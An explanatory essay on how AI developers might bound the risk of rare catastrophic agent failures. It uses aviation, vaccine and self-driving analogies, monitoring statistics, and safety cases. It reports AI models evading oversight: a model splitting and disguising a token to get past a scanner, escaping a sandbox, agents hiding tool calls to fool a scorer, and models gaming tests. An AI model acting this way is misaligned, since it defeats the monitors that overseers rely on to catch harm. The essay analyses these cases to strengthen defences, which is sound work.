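In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews how to respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. The directive did not mention MCAS because the FAA had removed the name from a draft, arguing that an unfamiliar term could confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, and most MAX crews learned only then that it existed.

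On December 3, the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not repair MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the directive in force. The estimate assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that a correct response meant reacting within ten seconds, which Boeing's test pilot had not managed.

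The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, which the agency expected by July 2019. A rough calculation helps explain why this may have seemed acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At most 387 of the aircraft were in service before the second crash, so at that rate the chance of a crash in the 14 weeks after the estimate was about 1%. But on March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after MCAS again activated wrongly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

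The assumption about pilots is a more likely explanation than bad luck, though events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. The expected number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail. If half of crews failed, the chance of a crash in those 14 weeks would have been about 40%. An expert panel later concluded that the FAA's method needed a substantial overhaul, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel.

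The main problem came after detection. Soon after the first crash, the FAA knew that a faulty sensor and MCAS were involved, and had already decided that Boeing must change the design. But at first it changed only the instructions to pilots, so the dangerous software stayed in use for more than four months. Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which increased exposure.

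The FAA's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them for certain tasks. AI developers make a similar assumption when they ask users to approve an agent's actions. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of paid testers rejected a dangerous command, whereas the FAA expected 99% of crews to respond correctly. The comparison is loose because the testers lacked a pilot's training and reasons to be careful. But developers can measure how often people catch a failure, and should do so before relying on people as a safeguard.

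### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Self-driving cars have a failure rate that everyone can compare with a human one. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. The calculation is the rule of three in reverse:

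n = −ln 0.05 / p = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of finishing the test without a death, and cars ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

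The robotaxi company Waymo has since covered almost this distance through staged release. It passed a million miles without a human driver in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Its safety data page lists a total of 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The table compares the fleet with human drivers on similar streets over the same distance. The crash counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is exact.

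| Outcome | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These reductions are large and chance can't explain them, but the comparison is less certain than the intervals suggest. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for crashes that human drivers don't report. The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the data exclude freeways and places with much snow. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, although they have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data.

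Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. The national rate in 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's total distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the national rate, and a single death would raise it to 1.75. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, so the right comparison for city streets could require more miles.

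Waymo has tried to fill the gap by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Like replaying old conversations with a new AI model, this method starts from situations that have already occurred. Human drivers had all of these crashes, so the simulations can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

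### What a staged release of cars could measure

Waymo's first million miles could reveal only common problems. Over that distance, human drivers would have about four injury crashes and a one-in-five chance of a serious-injury crash. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it had a lower rate of them than human drivers. Similarly, an AI company that starts by releasing a model to 1% of its traffic can detect only common problems at that stage.

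The early miles were also easier. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of a self-driving service in San Francisco that was first tested in parts of the city with fewer crashes than average. After the commercial launch, the service drove mainly in busier areas, where the expected human crash rate was more than 30% above the county's average. A developer that assumed the early crash rate would hold after launch could have been too optimistic, even if the software had not changed.

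Waymo's published figures combine every software version since driverless service began. Waymo argues that smaller groups would give weaker statistics, and that recent driving makes up most of the miles. But the overall record can't show whether the latest version is safe. If that version had driven 10 million miles, human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison. For each new version, Waymo relies on a separate assessment before release, which combines simulations, other tests and arguments about the design. The record on the road shows whether earlier assessments were right.

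### Where AI models differ

Each infant's reaction to a vaccine is almost independent of the others. If a million infants receive a vaccine that harms one in 10,000, about 100 will be harmed, and the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. Every Boeing 737 MAX carried the same flawed software, much as copies of an AI model share the same weights. The crashes still happened months apart, because the software failed only when a sensor on that aircraft was faulty. AI failures caused by individual users' strange requests are similarly spread out over time, but a web page that thousands of agents read on the same day can make many of them fail at once.

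Identical copies of a model do make problems easier to investigate and fix. A developer can give the same request to the same model a thousand times, but a doctor can't go back and see how a vaccinated infant would have fared without the vaccine. OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas Boeing needed months to redesign its software.

RotaShield did not change while it was on the market, so a case in June was evidence about a dose given in September. An AI company may replace its model before it can collect ten months of evidence. Heavy use partly makes up for the shorter time. If the imaginary company replaced its agent every two months, each version would still carry out 600 million tasks. A failure rate of one in 10 million would produce about 60 failures, enough to measure the rate fairly well if the company could recognize them. A rate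 of one in a billion would probably produce none before the next version arrived.

AI agents also have no good equivalent of the human crash rate. Police and highway agencies have counted crashes and miles for decades, but nobody keeps a similar record of how often office workers delete the wrong folder or send confidential files to a stranger. A developer can measure whether its new agent misbehaves less than the last one, but will struggle to show that it misbehaves less than the people it replaces. Incident reporting is weaker too. Self-driving companies must report crashes to a federal agency, while several of the AI incidents of 2026 became public because developers searched their own records and chose to publish what they found.

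The most important difference is how much harm one event can do. RotaShield's failures affected one infant at a time, and an aircraft accident can kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. These harms are terrible but limited, so a regulator can estimate the worst that a given amount of further use is likely to cause. By contrast, an AI agent can copy data, affect systems that many other people depend on, or spread malicious software, as happened in one of Anthropic's incidents.

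Without such a limit, even a good count of past events can be misleading. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $1 billion. The average cost is about $1 million per failure. But a developer that recorded 100 failures would have about a 90% chance of seeing only $1,000 failures, in which case it would estimate the average at $1,000.

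## When a single act makes monitoring too late

An after-the-fact monitor limits how often a failure repeats, so it offers little protection when the first event does most of the harm. Suppose the imaginary company's agents delete a shared folder once in 10 million tasks. In a year at full traffic, customers would lose about 365 folders without monitoring, but only one with a perfect monitor and an instant response. Now suppose that once in 10 billion tasks, an agent also releases malicious software that shuts down hospitals across a country. The company should expect 0.365 such attacks a year without monitoring and 0.306 with the same perfect monitor, because the monitor can prevent only attacks after the first. It therefore prevents more than 99% of the deletions but only 16% of the attacks.

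### Low stakes and high stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar distinction in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. We care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The developer can then train on the requests that users send, without having to foresee the difficult ones. When the requests change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the total harm is large.

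In the formal version, an AI makes T decisions in a row. The number ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost compared with any alternative, assuming that the AI behaves well afterwards. The latency k is the number of decisions that pass before the developer can train the AI on an earlier one. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned AI, within a constant multiple of

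ρ × k × √T.

This limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions raise it only tenfold, and the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple training problems, called convex problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but his argument is informal.

The product ρk is the damage that the AI could do before retraining, and the limit is useful only if this damage is small compared with everything at stake. The company can reduce k by detecting failures and responding faster, but ρ depends on what the agent can do. Deleting a folder might destroy an afternoon's work, so reducing k is worthwhile for failures of that size. One attack on hospitals could do more damage than the company would ever accept, no matter how far it reduced k.

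AI can be dangerous even when each action has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world in which any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could cause huge trouble there if people didn't understand what it was doing, and a monitor that judges one action at a time might never raise an alarm. He describes the rest of the alignment problem, outside low-stakes settings, as "handling catastrophes", and says researchers don't quite know how to formulate it.

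In *AGI ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers can learn from weaker systems, but that nobody will survive a sufficiently bad error with a system able to kill everyone, so developers must align such a system correctly on the "first critical try". He also expects many problems to stay hidden at safe levels of ability. For example, an AI may have no realistic way to replace its programmers until it is already dangerous. To study such a problem early, researchers would have to foresee it, produce it deliberately in a weaker system, and find a solution that still works in the stronger one.

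In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try but argues that developers can learn from earlier failures. He points out that researchers already have small models of alignment failures and can study in advance how an AI might deceive its developers. He also expects training to continue as ability gradually rises, with no sudden jump from safe to dangerous systems. His main worry is that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time.

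The imaginary company faces a milder version of the problem. Other developers could learn from an attack on hospitals, but that wouldn't help the patients. If the company has decided that it can't accept even one such attack, it needs good evidence before one happens.

### How much clean operation it would take

At one catastrophic act in 10 billion tasks, the chance of at least one in a year is

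1 − e^(−0.365) ≈ 31%.

To keep that chance to 1%, the rate must be no higher than

−ln 0.99 / 3,650,000,000 ≈ 2.75 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 2.75 in a trillion. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1.09 trillion clean tasks to show this with 95% confidence. That is 298 years of full traffic.

The size of the service makes no difference to the number of years. For any amount of future use, the ratio of clean tasks needed to tasks planned is

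ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.

A company that wants to limit the risk of a catastrophe to 1% therefore needs about 300 times as much clean operation as it plans to run. If traffic doubled, evidence would accumulate twice as fast, but the yearly exposure would also double. Accepting a 10% risk would still require 28 years of clean operation for each year of use.

Collecting the evidence from live use would defeat its purpose. An agent with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of causing one within 298 years. Staged rollout doesn't solve this either. A week at 1% of traffic has about a one-in-14,000 chance of including the catastrophic act, so the week will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe even if the agent is unsafe.

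### What a blocking monitor adds

A blocking monitor can prevent the first event. If p is the rate at which the agent attempts the act and m is the share of attempts that the monitor misses, the rate of harmful acts is

p × m.

The table assumes p is one in 10 billion. The last column gives the number of dangerous acts the monitor would have to catch without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is no higher than the one listed.

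| Miss rate | Harmful acts | Chance of at least one in a year | Test acts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no monitor) | 1 in 10 billion | 31% | None |
| 20% | 1 in 50 billion | 7.0% | 14 |
| 2.75% | 1 in 363 billion | 1.0% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.04% | 2,995 |

These test sizes assume that p is one in 10 billion, which the company doesn't know. If it ran 30 million tasks without misbehavior, it could put p below one in 10 million. To keep the yearly risk to 1%, the monitor could then miss no more than 2.75 acts in 100,000, and showing this would take about 109,000 test acts, all of them caught. If each result holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90%. Testing the agent alone would still take about 36,000 times as many tests.

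This saving is the best argument for a blocking monitor, but achieving it requires realistic dangerous acts to test with. An agent that attempts such an act in at most one of every 10 million tasks won't supply 109,000 of them, so testers must write them or make a model produce them. Anthropic's most realistic test of its monitor for coding agents used only 52 real actions, and the monitor missed 17% of them.

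The relevant miss rate is the one for acts that the agent would actually attempt. Suppose that the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the acts that testers wrote. In real use, a tenth of the agent's attempts are in a disguised form that the monitor misses half the time. The true miss rate is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1%.

The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1.8%, about 50 times higher than the tests suggested.

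Agents can create such disguises themselves. OpenAI reports that its long-running model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the complete token. The model also wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so a monitor that could read the reasoning had a much better chance of noticing.

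A monitor is also less effective if the agent can keep trying after each block. If every attempt has an independent 2.75% chance of getting through, at least one of 25 attempts will succeed about half the time. Blocking an action and letting the agent look for a safer way makes sense for mild failures, but if the failure could be catastrophic, the company should end the task at the first block and have a person investigate before the agent continues.

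### Whether milder failures will give warning

Another reply is that a catastrophe is unlikely to come without warning. An agent that would attack hospitals might first probe a few networks without success, and the company could stop it then. If the warnings are reliable, this argument is a strong one. Suppose that 1,000 precursors occur for every catastrophic act. At one precursor a day, 80% recall and a three-day response, the company should expect 4.25 precursors before the response ends. The expected number of catastrophes in that time is

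4.25 / 1,000 = 0.00425,

so the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.4%, compared with 31% over a year without a response. This assumes that the response also removes the tendency to cause the catastrophe.

But the company can't measure the ratio of 1,000 to one. If it recorded 365 precursors in a year and no catastrophes, it could conclude only, by the rule of three, that fewer than about one precursor in 122 leads to a catastrophe. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 does, it would need to record 3,000 precursors without a catastrophe, which would take more than eight years at one a day.

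Repairs can also change the ratio of precursors to catastrophic acts. Suppose the company trains the agent on its recorded precursors, and this removes 99% of the precursors but only half of the catastrophic acts. The old ratio would then give an estimate of one catastrophe in a trillion tasks, but the true rate would be one in 20 billion, which is 50 times higher. A drop in recorded precursors after a repair is therefore weak evidence about the rate of catastrophic acts, especially if the repair targeted the symptoms that the monitor detects.

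The monitor must also be able to detect the precursors. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained disguised tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The agents were testing ways to fool an automated scorer, but the same record would also have misled a human reader.

After monitoring detects a precursor, someone has to act on it. OpenAI staff saw signs of the message board in May and June 2026 and let the evaluation continue. In the imaginary service, if reviewers dismissed the first 29 detected precursors and acted on the 30th, the chance of a catastrophe before the response ended would rise from 0.4% to about 4%. The Hugging Face attack supports the claim that serious failures have precursors, but it also shows that people may not recognize what those precursors mean.

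Warnings are much less useful when agents share a trigger. In the earlier example, a trigger makes 1% of a day's tasks fail, which is 100,000 failures. If one in 1,000 of those failures is catastrophic, the company has about 100 catastrophes on the same day as its first warnings.

An agent may also wait until it is likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one failed attempt comes before the first success is

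1 − s.

An agent that tries whenever it has a 1% chance of success will almost always fail visibly first, while one that waits for a 99% chance will fail first only once in 100 times. Greater skill can also make visible failures before a success rarer, even if the agent doesn't plan to wait. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it worked in, whereas earlier models had given up without finding one.

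Christiano doubts that AI systems will hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to misbehave. Developers constantly train models to do impressive work, so training selects against models that hold back. He expects developers to see an AI do something slightly less impressive than building a very dangerous technology before any AI can build one. This is a good reason to expect warning of dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to expect warning of dangerous intentions, because an agent could do excellent work every day and misbehave only when it expected to succeed. Christiano accepts that, beyond some level of ability, AI systems with very different motives would all do well in training.

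### When one approach can replace the other

Monitoring can replace most of a pre-release bound when each event costs little. Suppose that restoring a folder costs $500 and the company can accept an average loss of $10,000, or 20 events, before it stops the failure. With 80% recall and a three-day response, the highest acceptable misbehavior rate comes from

1.25 + p × 10,000,000 × 3 = 20,

which gives a rate of one in 1.6 million. The company would need 4.8 million clean tests to show that its agent meets this standard. At 1% of traffic, the acceptable rate is one in 16,000, which takes only 48,000 tests. The company's original test of 100,000 tasks would be enough for that first stage. So monitoring doesn't remove the need for a bound, but together with a staged rollout it can bring the bound within reach of a modest test.

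This works if the company can repair or tolerate the damage, knows the monitor's recall for this kind of failure, and can withdraw the agent. The failures must also occur separately, since a burst of them could exceed the budget before anyone responds.

Monitoring can prevent even a severe harm if the company notices and responds before the harm is done. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. In a separate incident in September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

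Eighteen minutes is soon enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day. It may be too late for something like the malicious package from Anthropic's evaluation, which 15 outside systems installed in about an hour, and it is far too late for a destructive command that finishes in seconds. The company can sometimes gain time by building in a delay. If it holds every large payment for an hour, for example, after-the-fact review works like a blocking monitor during that hour because the payment hasn't taken effect yet.

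A bound on the failure rate can replace monitoring when the agent will do a small, fixed number of tasks. Suppose the company needs an agent to convert 1,000 archived records. By the 300-to-one ratio, about 300,000 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in the real job is at most 1%. This holds only if the agent, its tools and the kind of record stay the same, the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test, and the grader doesn't miss failures.

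A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor the model afterwards, so it would have to rely on a pre-release bound on the rate of misbehavior. But none of the conditions for that bound hold, because outsiders will change the model, choose its tasks and run it as often as they like.

### When neither is enough

Neither approach is enough for an agent that carries out billions of tasks and could do unacceptable, irreversible harm in one of them. In that case, the company can restrict what the agent can do. In Christiano's terms, this lowers ρ, the most harm that one decision can do. Suppose only one task in 1,000 requires the agent to publish software. If the risk was spread evenly across tasks, removing that permission from all the others cuts the yearly chance of the hospital attack from 31% to about 0.04%. The chance does not fall at all if the risk was entirely in the tasks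 that need the permission. The company could also reduce the chance by having a person approve each publication or by limiting how many systems can install the software in the first hour.

Restrictions can fail too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI isolates its models in sandboxes and virtual machines, cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. But it concluded from the Hugging Face attack that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models, so it also uses monitoring and other safeguards.

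Several layers of safeguards reduce the risk most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each fail once in 100 times and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But if one attack in 1,000 defeats all three for the same reason, they fail together about once in 1,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether four influential categories of safety techniques share failures. A company that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards needs evidence that they fail independently.

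Evidence from inside the model could help when its behavior looks good in every test. A probe like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors might detect that a model is planning to break out of its environment before it acts. Internal activity could also help researchers estimate the probability of an act when they can't find any input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition was an early attempt at this, but they tested it only on single tokens in very small models.

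For the imaginary company, a probe would be a new kind of precursor detector. The company would still need to know how often the probe misses real plans for catastrophic acts, and it has no examples of these. A model may not represent a plan to attack hospitals in the same way as the lies about homework it was trained to show. Internal evidence is more convincing if it comes from several methods and if developers haven't trained the model to satisfy them, but so far it can't support a figure of 2.75 in a trillion.

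The remaining option is to withhold the agent. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had earlier delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Smaller runs are a sensible way to learn cheaply, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because some failures may appear only at the larger scale.

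Withholding a release also does not remove the risks of training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began, and it puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage. Yudkowsky expects that when one developer holds back, others will build equally dangerous systems before long. Holding back therefore gains time, and its value depends on how the developer and its competitors use that time.

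### What developers and critics propose

OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, or releasing a system in steps and learning from each one, on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. Its experience with the long-running model is good evidence that a limited first stage can reveal unknown failures. But OpenAI and the outside world could tolerate those failures, and they happened often enough for a small group of users to see them. The argument is much weaker for an act that is both rarer and more harmful.

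Critics of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack object that it mainly treats symptoms, such as cheating on impossible tasks and collaborating with unauthorized agents, and that the next failure may look different. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may differ from this one and says it is working on more general alignment methods. Some critics also warn that the attack was unusually easy to investigate because the agents weren't trying hard to hide from people. Agents that did try hard might leave no clear warning.

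The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench ineffective rules, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. This dilemma is worst for rare catastrophes, because conclusive data might not exist until one has happened.

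Bengio and colleagues also give an example of companies acting without conclusive data. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They treated a possible dangerous ability as enough reason for protection, so they did not need to know how often such misuse would happen. This approach avoids having to measure a tiny misbehavior rate, but it leaves open how strong the protection must be.

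OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covers cases where monitoring after the fact comes too late. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for models with High capability. If a model has Critical capability, meaning it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, the safeguards must also be in place during development.

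In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the imaginary agent could combine test results with evidence about its permissions, its blocking monitor and how those two safeguards might fail together. This suits rare catastrophes better than a single test result, since no test could be large enough.

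OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a finished model's internal or public use. The guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, a system that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm, and thresholds for stopping if models recognize tests too often. They also recommend storing transcripts where agents can't alter them, which would make precursors easier to see.

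By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage. It relies most on isolation during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and other controls. This is the difficult step for preventing a rare catastrophe, because exposure grows just as isolation weakens.

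OpenAI then proposed an industry-wide limit on model ability. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model. Progress toward each threshold would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. One reason OpenAI gave for common standards is that they would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

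Perplexity measures a model's ability and doesn't directly measure misbehavior. That may be an advantage, because developers can measure perplexity precisely but can't precisely measure a misbehavior rate of one in 10 billion. The weak point is deciding whether monitoring is good enough for a given level of ability, because developers would again need to know how often monitoring misses acts that the model has not yet attempted.

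### What the law asks for

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages the risks covered by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

The California law, as passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident, and New York's RAISE Act doesn't set a maximum misbehavior rate either. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, are expected to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can do so in words instead of numbers. A developer could therefore comply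 with all three without estimating whether its model's misbehavior rate was closer to one in a million or one in a trillion.

The laws are more precise about reporting.

| Rule, as first adopted | Time allowed for a report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for some other harms |

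These deadlines can protect other people from a repeat of the failure. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the incident to tell Services Australia, almost twice the longest deadline in the table. But the deadlines run only from when the developer learns of an incident, which may have taken OpenAI 54 days. Even a report within 24 hours would come long after a malicious package had spread to other systems.
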